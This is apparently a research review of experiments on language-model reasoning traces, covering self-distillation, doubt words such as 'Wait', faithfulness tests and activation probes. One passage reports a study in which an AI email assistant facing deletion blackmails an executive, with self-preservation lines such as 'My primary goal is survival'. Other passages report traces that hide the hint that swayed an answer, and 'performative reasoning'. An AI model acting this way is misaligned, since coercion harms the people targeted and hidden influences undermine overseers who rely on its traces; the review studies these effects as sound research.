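The hesitant traces serve as a control, which the group's earlier study of training without doubt lacked. Fine-tuning this model on these 800 ordinary traces of its own does little harm, so the large losses must come from something about the confident traces.

### Learning from a teacher that knows the solution

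In on-policy self-distillation, the student generates an attempt at a problem. The teacher, which has the solution in its prompt, computes next-token probabilities at each position in that attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The basic loss at each position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p ln(p/q) over the vocabulary, where p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. If the student gives "Wait" 30% and "So" 70%, while the teacher gives them 5% and 95%, the loss is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.95), or about 0.32. Training reduces this loss by making "Wait" less likely.

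When Kim and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in this way on 14,000 mathematics problems, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 12% and Qwen3-1.7B's by 46%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.7% to 56.0%. Asking the teacher to express as much uncertainty as possible made its solutions somewhat longer and more hesitant, but the student still lost much of its accuracy.

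Training also lowered the R1 student's average entropy per token from 0.378 to 0.248. Its next-token predictions became more confident on average, but it got more answers wrong.

Other researchers had reported that self-distillation improves results in chemistry while shortening responses. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, and the test questions are of the same types. They tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, which contain unfamiliar problems, self-distillation did the most harm when the training set was smallest. A model can apparently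 drop the exploratory text on problems like those it has practised, but doing so lowers its accuracy when it has to find a new approach.

### Answers stated before they are derived

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that does not involve doubt. A model that knows the answer may write a justification for it, and a student that copies these justifications does not learn how to find an answer.

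They had Qwen3-8B write traces for 935 mathematics problems with two prompts. One gave only the problem, while the other also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only correct traces and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. On MATH-500, the model trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1%, almost the same as before fine-tuning, and the one trained on traces written with the answer scored 78.9%. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the two models scored 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively.

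The answer-conditioned traces were about a quarter shorter, so Lee and colleagues also cut each ordinary trace to the length of its counterpart while keeping the correct answer. A model trained on the shortened traces scored 95.0%, which rules out length as the cause of the 16.2-point loss. Length could still explain the result of Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the confident traces were about six times shorter than the hesitant ones.

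Including the answer in the prompt did little harm by itself. When the prompt told the model to derive the answer first and state it only at the end, the student scored 90.7%. With two more neutral instructions, it scored 93.7% and 94.3%. Most of the harm therefore came from asking for reasoning that leads to a given answer.

Lee and colleagues then looked for the harmful part of the traces. In 438 of the 935, the answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning. A model trained on these scored 64.2%, compared with 86.2% for one trained on the other 497. The choice of problems does not explain this gap, because models trained on ordinary traces for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%. When they deleted only the line in which the answer first appeared, typically about 1.4% of the trace, the score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%. The deletion left nearly all the other text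 in place, including any hedging, so a lack of hedging cannot account for most of the loss.

The students also learned to state the answer early. On MATH-500, the model trained on answer-conditioned traces did so in 48.7% of its own traces, compared with 36.5% for the model trained on ordinary ones. It also failed to answer within the token limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other model, and wrote longer responses even though its training traces were shorter. Self-distillation made Kim and colleagues' models write less, so the two procedures seem to damage models in different ways.

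Both groups tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the results support the same conclusion. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, training on answer-conditioned traces raised its MATH-500 score from 79.6% to 82.4%, which was 7.3 points below its score after training on ordinary traces. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, training on confident traces lowered its score from 92.2% to 65.5%. The different starting scores show that the test set-ups differed, but early answers alone are unlikely to have caused the drop in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

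Two traces printed by Kim and colleagues suggest that training on confident traces may also have gone wrong because those traces leave out the search for a method. The problem is to count the ways to place eight rooks on squares of one colour on a 9×9 board so that none attacks another. Without help, the model considered several other methods before it noticed the key fact, that the squares of each colour form two groups that share no row or column. When it was shown the solution, it went straight to the two groups. It still gave the total only at the end, but it assumed the method, so a student copying the trace would see no example of how to find one.

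### Taking away only the words of doubt

Kim and colleagues also penalised doubt markers directly, without showing the model a solution. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO but capped the score of every doubt marker at −0.5. In the earlier example, where 4 of 16 attempts are correct, a "Wait" in a correct attempt would score −0.5, while the algebra around it would still score +1.73.

Accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. Knowledge of the solution can't have caused this loss, but the responses also became shorter, which may have contributed. The result is causal evidence that the penalty lowered accuracy. Kim and colleagues take it as causal evidence that suppressing doubt does harm, but the penalty may also have suppressed checks and changes of method. The penalised words included "check" and "alternatively", which often introduce actual work.

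In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, which raised its average score on four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 66.3%. When they removed all keywords such as "wait" and "let me think again" from the traces before training, the model still scored 63.0%. Removing a fifth of the keywords gave 62.3% and removing half gave 65.9%. The loss did not grow steadily as more keywords were removed, so much of the 3.3-point drop could be chance.

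The table compares how well these experiments separate the possible causes.

| Change | Fewer doubt markers | Shorter traces | Writer knew the answer | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: confident instead of hesitant traces | Yes | Yes, about sixfold | Yes | −30.8 points, AIME 2024 |
| Kim and colleagues: penalty on doubt markers | Yes | Yes | No | Lower |
| Lee and colleagues: answer-conditioned instead of ordinary traces | Not counted | Yes, by about a quarter | Yes | −16.2 points, MATH-500 |
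| Lee and colleagues: ordinary traces cut short | Not counted | Yes, by about a quarter | No | −0.1 points, MATH-500 |
| Li and colleagues: keywords removed | Yes | Probably slightly | No | −3.3 points, four tests |

Only one experiment removed the hesitant words without using a known answer or greatly shortening the traces, and it had the smallest loss that might be due to missing doubt. The words themselves therefore seem to matter much less than the exploration and checking that usually come with them.

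In *Aha-Flow Distillation*, Wang and Peng (2026) had a language model replace hedges in reasoning traces with statements of what the writer is doing. For example, "Hmm, this seems complex" became "I'm noticing that this is getting complex", and "But wait, let me check the constraints" became "I'm now checking the constraints". They instructed the model to keep every formula, dead end and correction in the original order.

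The teacher had the rewritten traces in its prompt while it scored the student's attempts, as in on-policy self-distillation. The student did not copy the traces. In the final method, half of the examples used a rewritten trace with an instruction to reason directly and confidently, and the other half used a short solution with the usual instruction. Compared with using only short solutions, this mix raised the average score on two mathematics competitions from 60.8% to 61.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.5% to 58.6% for Qwen3-4B.

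The larger model's gain is 3 more correct answers out of 720, with 30 problems in each competition and 12 attempts per problem. Wang and Peng's run of the older method scored 2.5 points above its published result, so variation between runs could easily produce gains of this size. The comparison closest to a test of wording also found almost no difference. Qwen3-8B scored 59.2% when the teacher saw only hesitant traces and 59.5% when half of them were rewritten versions. Confident wording did no visible harm when the checks and corrections stayed in, at least in traces used as information for a teacher.

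### When a teacher's probability moves to "Wait"

A teacher model given the solution could in principle train a student model to express doubt when it is useful, by making "Wait" more likely just after the student makes a mistake. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. They collected Qwen3-1.7B's wrong attempts at logic puzzles and mathematics problems, and had language models mark the sentences that contained errors. Qwen3-1.7B then scored each attempt as the teacher, with its prompt containing either the reference solution or a written critique that quoted the faulty sentences and explained their errors.

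The table shows how often the added information made a word such as "Wait", "But" or "However" the teacher's most likely next token after a sentence.

| Task | Solution, after an error | Solution, after a correct sentence | Critique, after an error | Critique, after a correct sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 4.9% | 4.9% | 23.9% | 7.7% |
| Mathematics, medium | 3.7% | 2.9% | 9.0% | 5.2% |
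| Mathematics, hard | 2.6% | 2.6% | 10.6% | 4.8% |

The teacher was hardly more likely to favour such words after an error than elsewhere when given the solution, but about two to three times as likely when given a critique. Maniparambil and colleagues explain that finding an error requires comparing the attempt with the solution step by step. A teacher that only scores existing text never writes out this comparison, whereas writing a critique first means the comparison is done before scoring.

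GPT-5.2 wrote the main critiques and was also one of the two judges that confirmed the marked errors, which may exaggerate how well the critiques matched the errors. But a related test on errors marked by people also found that critiques made the teacher react at the faulty step, while reference solutions did not. Qwen3-1.7B's own critiques pointed near a marked error in about a fifth of cases, compared with roughly 60% for GPT-5.2's.

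This may explain part of what happened to Kim and colleagues' models. Their teacher was given the solution, and its predictions diverged from the student's especially strongly at doubt markers. The divergence averaged 0.076 over common tokens but reached 0.516 for "Hmm". If such a teacher lowers the probability of doubt markers in general without raising it after errors, the student will lose useful checks along with needless ones.

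Maniparambil and colleagues also used critiques while a model was writing. They took failed attempts by Olmo-3-32B-Think at hard mathematics problems, cut each at the first sentence its critique had flagged, and let the model continue with the critique and the sentence "Wait, I should correct this reasoning." On 19 problems that the model had not solved in eight tries, 9.3% of the continuations were correct, compared with 4.3% when only the "Wait" sentence was inserted, at a fixed depth. Knowing where the mistake is seems to help more than expressing doubt alone. But the model had seen the reference solution when it wrote the critiques, so this was not unaided self-correction.

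### Does the content of a copied trace matter?

Li and colleagues damaged their training traces in several other ways. They conclude that students learn mainly from the structure of a trace, meaning how its steps follow from one another, and that the content of individual steps matters little.

| Training traces | Average accuracy on four tests |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
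| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5% |

Deleting steps did more harm than removing keywords, which fits the view that Kim and colleagues' confident traces lacked exploration as well as hesitant words. The model trained with 67% of the steps deleted was less accurate at mathematics than the original model, even though it used reasoning keywords 45 times as often and wrote nine times as much.

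The random digits are weaker evidence that content is unimportant. Suppose a trace contains "1 + 1 = 2" and each digit has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random one. The last digit is still 2 in 37% of copies, because the replacement is sometimes also a 2, while each of the other digits appears in 7%. A student that learns these frequencies still ranks the right digit first. When every digit is random, all ten are equally common and accuracy collapses. The student may tolerate errors because enough of the correct content survives.

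Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, removed the connection between trace and problem. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30×30 mazes. The training traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly visits the cell with the lowest g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal, counted in rows plus columns and ignoring walls. Each line of a trace has an exact meaning, so a program can check whether the whole trace is valid.

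One group of models learned from correct traces. Another learned from swapped traces, each taken from a maze other than the one in the prompt and followed by the correct path for the prompt's maze. The table shows the share of mazes solved.

| Training traces | Maze without loops | Maze with random walls | Cave-like maze, after training on random walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the path | 10.0% | not given | not given |
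| Correct | 79.9% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

In these tests, irrelevant traces worked at least as well as correct ones, and far better than no traces. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and swapped traces, accuracy was lowest at intermediate mixtures. The researchers suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning. A model that always sees irrelevant traces can learn to ignore their content and work out the path from the maze itself, perhaps using the extra tokens for computation.

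Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the path widened the gap between accuracy and valid reasoning. For the model trained on correct traces of mazes with random walls, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Trace length was also a poor guide to the difficulty of unfamiliar mazes. A model trained on complex mazes solved only 5 of 100 trivial ones with the start and goal in open space, and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

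These experiments prove that a model can benefit from a trace unrelated to the problem. Models trained on correct traces may still use them, because two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. In the mazes without loops, 97.7% of the correct paths from the model trained on correct traces came after a completely valid trace, which is consistent with the model using the trace. The content of a trace can also affect what a student learns. Lee and colleagues, for example, recovered 24.6 points by deleting one line.

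### The case against calling traces "thinking"

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue from the maze results and similar work that researchers should stop describing traces as reasoning or thinking. They prefer "intermediate tokens" or "derivational traces". They accept that traces improve accuracy and do not object to studying how, but they reject the assumption that a user can read a trace as an account of how the model reached its answer.

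Part of their case is about how traces affect readers. In one of the group's studies, student models trained on R1's traces were the most accurate, but people rated those traces the least interpretable of the kinds tested. In another, people who could not check an answer were more likely to accept a wrong one when they saw the trace or a summary of it. The word "thinking" may encourage this misplaced trust, but the studies did not test the effect of the word.

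Their argument about "aha" is weaker. They write that a person may say it after a sudden change of mental state, but that a model has no such state and its next computation differs only in that the text contains one more token. But that token also adds stored activations that can affect later text. Whether a particular "aha" or "Wait" goes with a large internal change has to be measured and cannot be inferred from the model's design.

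Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a trace works like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can understand the trace. Meaningless traces could work this way, but the suggestion isn't evidence that traces are meaningless, since adding a correct intermediate result to a prompt also helps.

They acknowledge that other researchers have found reflection-like patterns in traces that are associated with higher accuracy. They reply that models trained on human text will imitate how people talk through a problem, so a readable passage may match the computation only by accident. They also treat Korbak and colleagues' call to keep traces monitorable as a sign that the link between traces and computation is fragile.

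However, the maze results do not refute Korbak and colleagues' argument about hard tasks. Models trained on swapped traces solved most mazes without writing any relevant intermediate results, so these mazes did not require them.

Kambhampati and colleagues recommend that users check the answer independently instead of relying on the trace. This is sound advice for a maze or a mathematics problem, where a program can check the answer, but many questions people ask these models have no such test.

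## Testing whether each written step affects the answer

The maze experiments show that a trace can raise accuracy even when its content is irrelevant. Researchers test whether a model uses the content of an ordinary trace by changing part of the text and checking whether the answer changes. The results depend on how they change the text and whether the model must then answer immediately or can continue reasoning.

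### Cutting traces short and inserting mistakes

Several of these tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Most of the experiments used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice questions after about four sentences of reasoning. In the truncation test, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In the mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the assistant continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When the other model changed 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and chose a wrong option.

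The table shows four of the eight tasks. Both scores range from 0, meaning the answer stayed the same wherever the change was made, to 1, meaning the answer was always different.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Truncation score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
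| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model's answers depended heavily on its reasoning in algebra but hardly at all in easy science, where the model was just as accurate without the reasoning. Answers can also depend on reasoning that barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. This did not improve accuracy, so this model gained nothing from extra tokens alone. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that the choice of words did not carry hidden useful information. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, because the larger model could answer more of the questions without reasoning.

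In the mistake test, an unchanged answer can mean that the model did not use the altered sentence, or that it detected the error and corrected it. This matters for models distilled from R1, which often recheck their work. Truncation avoids the problem because it adds no false text. *LIFT* (2025) removes a step and everything after it, then measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after the full trace and 0.3 after the truncated one, the drop is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. This drop measures the combined effect of all the removed steps, not the effect of any one of them.

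### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each sentence separately. Their method has four steps:

1. Record the answer the model gives after its full trace.
2. Cut the trace just after the sentence of interest, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability that the model gives the recorded answer.
3. Alter the sentence and measure the probability again. Each number in the sentence goes up or down by 1, 2 or 3. If the sentence contains no numbers, delete it.
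4. Alter the numbers in all the earlier sentences as well, then repeat steps 2 and 3.

The sentence therefore has one effect when the earlier steps are intact, E_intact, and another when they are altered, E_altered. The True-Thinking Score is half the sum of their sizes:

TTS = ½ (|E_intact| + |E_altered|)

For example, the constructed trace includes a check that lists the multiples of 4 and counts 10 of them. The probabilities below are invented.

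| Earlier steps | P(answer is 10), check as written | P(answer is 10), check altered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Altered | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The score is ½ (0.02 + 0.40), or 0.21. The check has almost no effect when the earlier steps are intact, because the model already had the answer, but it has a large effect when those steps contain wrong numbers, so the model can use it. A test that only removed or altered the check in the original trace would miss the large effect.

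Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005, meaning its two effects add up to no more than one percentage point. In the 2026 revision of the paper, they report that nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on the MATH problems are decorative, as are about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Decorative and influential steps alternate within the same trace.

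For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME problems, the average score per step was about 0.03. 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. The steps above 0.3 account for nearly all of the average, so the other 94% must average close to zero.

Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were self-checks. In one trace, a model found that the side of an octagon is 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then wrote "Wait, but let me compute" the value "more accurately", and got 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check, a confirmatory reflection, scored below 0.005.

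### Removing decorative steps and making a model use them

If low-scoring steps contribute little, removing them should barely affect accuracy. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and had the model answer again. Accuracy stayed about the same, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. The model may still have needed to write some of the low-scoring steps to arrive at the higher-scoring ones.

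They also fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces after removing half of the steps.

| | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 88% | 732 | 76% | 349 |
| After | 88% | 488 | 87% | 279 |

The paper describes this as a 66% reduction in length, but 488 is two thirds of 732, so the traces became one third shorter.

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether they could make a model use a step it had ignored. They separately averaged the model's activations over steps that scored at least 0.9 and steps that scored 0, then subtracted one average from the other. They added the resulting direction to the activations of a chosen step as the model processed it, a technique called steering.

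They first applied steering to steps with altered numbers, in cases where the model had ignored the altered step and still answered correctly. On problems from the AMC competition, steering at the most effective layer made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B follow the altered step and answer wrongly in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random direction of the same size. The effect was much weaker in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, at 17.6%, where increasing the model's attention to the step worked better.

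The next test used cases in which the earlier steps contained errors and the model answered wrongly despite a correct decorative self-check. Steering the model towards the check at the best layer corrected about 51% of these answers. The check therefore contained information the model could use but had not used.

### A different test with a different result

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning trace and counted how often the answer changed. Their results for models distilled from R1 are almost the opposite of Zhao and colleagues'. On GSM8K, deleting a sentence changed the answer 91.3% of the time for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model and 92.5% for the 70-billion one. For six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the figure was between 1% and 11%.

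The distilled models' figures look too high. When Basu and Chakraborty gave the models one sentence of the trace, the models reached their original answer only about 6% of the time, which is suspiciously low for school word problems they should often solve from the question alone. The edited prompts may have disrupted the answer, or the software may have failed to find it. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the distilled models' results to reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek trained its models of these sizes by imitation alone.

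### Letting the model continue

A sentence such as "Wait, let me try another method" contains no result, so it can only help by changing what the model writes next. A test that forces an immediate answer can't detect this effect.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence in a trace affects the final answer. They chose ten MATH problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For every sentence, the model generated 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it, each running to a final answer. A sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of final answers in the two sets. Because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again when it starts from just before the original,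 they kept only the continuations from that point whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, according to an automatic similarity measure.

Bogdan and colleagues also tested forced answering on the same traces, and the two methods ranked the sentences differently. With forced answers, calculations had the largest effect. When the model could continue reasoning, the largest effects came from sentences that made a plan and sentences they label "uncertainty management", which includes backtracking. Calculations mattered less because the plan had usually determined them already. The same pattern appeared in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

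One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four and got 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Over the next few sentences, fewer and fewer continuations reached 19. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share of correct continuations rose sharply. Forced answering did not detect the importance of this sentence, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

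### Which doubts matter

Backtracking ranks near the top in *Thought Anchors*, although Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of reflections leave the answer unchanged. The two results cover different parts of the trace. Bogdan and colleagues excluded every sentence after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, which removes most of the rechecks that Kang and colleagues counted. They also chose problems that the model did not reliably solve. Doubts can change the answer mainly before it is settled.

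Sentences labelled "self-checking", such as "Let me verify", scored lower than backtracking sentences. The uncertainty category ranked high, but it also includes expressions of confusion and proposals of other methods, so its rank reflects an average over several kinds of sentence.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) shows that two similar doubts can have very different effects on the answer. In one geometry trace, a model wrote that it had perhaps "made an error in the problem setup" and would check again. This did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That sentence led it to a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching that final answer from about 52% to 94%.

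Du and colleagues measured these chances with 50 continuations per step. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps were consequential with its thinking mode off, and even fewer were with it on. In correct solutions, expressions of uncertainty were among the kinds of step most likely to be consequential.

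The steps that affect the answer are hard to identify by reading. The best language model that Du and colleagues used as a judge without training it for the task scored about one-ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task did fairly well on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but reached only 10% to 20% of the possible score on traces that ended in a correct one. A reader therefore can't tell from the wording whether a sentence such as "maybe my error is in…" will affect the answer.

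A doubt can also affect the later text without affecting the answer. *Thought Anchors* describes a trace about how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The student got 89 and wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." That sentence made several later checks 25 to 32 percentage points more likely. But the student had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, and the trace still ended in a wrong answer.

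### Sentences the model would not have written

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that a company is about to delete it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team collected traces ending in blackmail from four reasoning models and asked which sentences led to it.

When a sentence is removed from a trace, the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept regenerating the text until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the trace, and then compared the outcomes. By this measure, the sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered most. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect. By the simpler measure from *Thought Anchors*, all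 kinds of sentences had looked about equally important. The experiment had no category for backtracking, so it doesn't show whether doubt matters more or less than planning.

In a second experiment, Macar and colleagues inserted expressions of doubt, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this", to see whether they would deter the models from blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other traces hardly changed the rate of blackmail. The effect was much larger when the team had the model generate many possible next sentences and picked one that expressed doubt. This may be partly because these sentences fit the context. In one trace, the model generated "However, that's speculative", which referred to a particular plan and led the model to drop it.

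This could mean that Kim and colleagues, who inserted stock phrases of doubt into failed solutions, underestimated the effect of a model's own expressions of doubt. But the contrast was less clear in mathematics, where the model's next few words showed no response to a handwritten sentence in only 9% of cases, compared with 32% for sentences the model had generated itself.

### Does "decorative" mean "unfaithful"?

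A redundant check can still be faithful, because a model could carry out a second calculation, get the same result, and report it accurately. Zhao and colleagues describe the check in the octagon problem as unfaithful because it did not affect the answer, but that is not enough to show it was unfaithful. Lanham and colleagues similarly note that reasoning can be faithful even when it comes after the model has settled on an answer, and that it can affect the answer without being faithful.

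Altering the earlier steps is meant to deal with redundancy, since a check that the model can use should affect the answer more when the rest of the trace is wrong. This helps, but it puts one correct sentence among many with wrong numbers, which did not happen in the original trace, and the model may follow the majority. A low score shows that the model did not rely on the check in the altered trace, but the check may still have affected the original answer.

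Basu and Chakraborty accept that redundant reasoning would look decorative in their test, but wrongly argue that redundancy can't explain their lowest results. By their formula, if deleting a step changes the answer only 0.1% of the time, the model must have at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer, but two would be enough. If either route is sufficient, deleting a step from one leaves the other intact, and the answer never changes.

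The True-Thinking Score is also poorly suited to measuring the effect of hedges. If the sentence is "the last is probably 48", the test might change it to "the last is probably 50". This leaves "probably" in place, so the score measures the effect of the number. A sentence such as "Wait, but that might not cover the entire quadrilateral" has no numbers, so the test deletes it and forces an answer before the doubt can lead to further reasoning. When the test alters the earlier steps, it leaves all their hedges in place too. Low scores for such sentences are therefore weak evidence about whether written doubt affects the answer.

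Forced answering is unnatural for these models because the words "The final result is" prompt them to answer at a point where they otherwise would not.

The share of decorative steps also depends on the cut-off. Zhao and colleagues found that steering directions derived from steps scoring below 0.03 had almost no effect, which suggests that these steps have no more influence than steps scoring zero. Raising the cut-off from 0.005 to 0.03 would class more steps as decorative. But steps that have little effect individually can have a large effect together. Du and colleagues examined cases where Qwen3-1.7B reached a wrong answer in thinking mode. The model's chance of giving that answer had risen gradually in 59% of these cases, and one step accounted for at least half of the rise in only 24%.

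A step can be essential to the solution and still score zero when the model is free to continue. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that always evaluates a logical expression correctly. The model has to work out each part, but no particular sentence changes its chance of success, because it would have written an equivalent one anyway.

All these tests measure whether a step affects the answer, not whether it accurately describes the model's processing. For example, the word "probably" could match the model's internal confidence exactly and still have no effect on the answer.

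*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) makes a similar distinction between efficiency and faithfulness. A trace is faithful but inefficient if the model actually follows a detour that contributes nothing to the answer. It is efficient but unfaithful if the steps lead to the answer but depend on something missing from the trace.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a note saying that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 traces that reached this answer without mentioning the note, then pasted the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the note. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. The written steps clearly affected the answer, even though they omitted the note that had influenced them.

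## Reading the model's internal state while it hesitates

To find out whether a written doubt matches anything inside the model, researchers examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token. The simplest probes multiply each number by a learned weight and add up the results. Steering changes the activations by adding a vector to them. Zhao and colleagues used it to make a model follow steps it had ignored.

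A probe can show that the activations contain some information, such as the answer the model will give, but not that the model uses it. Steering can show that a direction affects what the model writes, but the model may not rely on that direction when it isn't being steered.

### Probes that detect a correct answer

If a model's activations already indicate that its answer is right, another "Wait" is less likely to express real doubt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for this signal in five models distilled from R1 and in QwQ-32B. They split each trace wherever "wait", "alternatively" or a similar expression began a new line of reasoning, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to check the intermediate answer in each piece. They then trained a probe to predict whether that answer was right from the last layer's activations at the end of the piece.

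The main score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the score was 0.84 on MATH problems but only 0.67 on logic puzzles. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, it was above 0.9 on AIME, although that test had only 104 intermediate answers from 25 problems. A probe trained on the Llama student's MATH traces ranked its AIME answers fairly well, at 0.76, but the probabilities the probe gave were off by 0.28 on average.

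The signal was partly present before the model had written the answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece and 79% at its best. About 77% of this model's intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would be almost as accurate as the probe at its best. The ranking score is not inflated by a high share of right answers.

Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the Llama student early. When they ended each trace at the first answer that the probe rated at least 90% likely to be right, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and token use fell 19%. A threshold of 85% cut token use by 24% and lowered accuracy to 88.2%. Stopping every trace after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at similar token use.

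They conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use this information efficiently. The savings show that an outside classifier can use it. But that classifier was trained on thousands of answers marked against a key, and its scores pool many problems. Part of its score, and part of the savings, could come from recognising easy problems, on which most intermediate answers are right. That would be useful for stopping early, but it is different from detecting that a particular answer has just become correct.

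### When the answer is readable before the text commits to it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways to predict, partway through a trace, which answer the model will finally give:

- **An attention probe** reads the activations of all the tokens so far and learns which tokens to weight most heavily. On R1's traces for easy questions, it predicted the final answer 88% of the time, averaged over the whole trace. A probe that read one token at a time managed 32%, close to the 28% expected by chance.
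- **Forced answering** closes the reasoning and starts an answer for the model, which then has a single token to pick A, B, C or D. This leaves no room for the hidden extra reasoning that Koh and colleagues found after forced stops.
- **A monitor**, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the partial trace and names the answer the text is leaning towards. Its instructions tell it not to solve the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text gives no clear sign.

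The main models were a later 671-billion-parameter version of R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The easy questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall, and the hard ones from GPQA-Diamond.

On the easy questions, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On the hard questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern performative reasoning, meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were working out an answer that its activations already indicate with high confidence.

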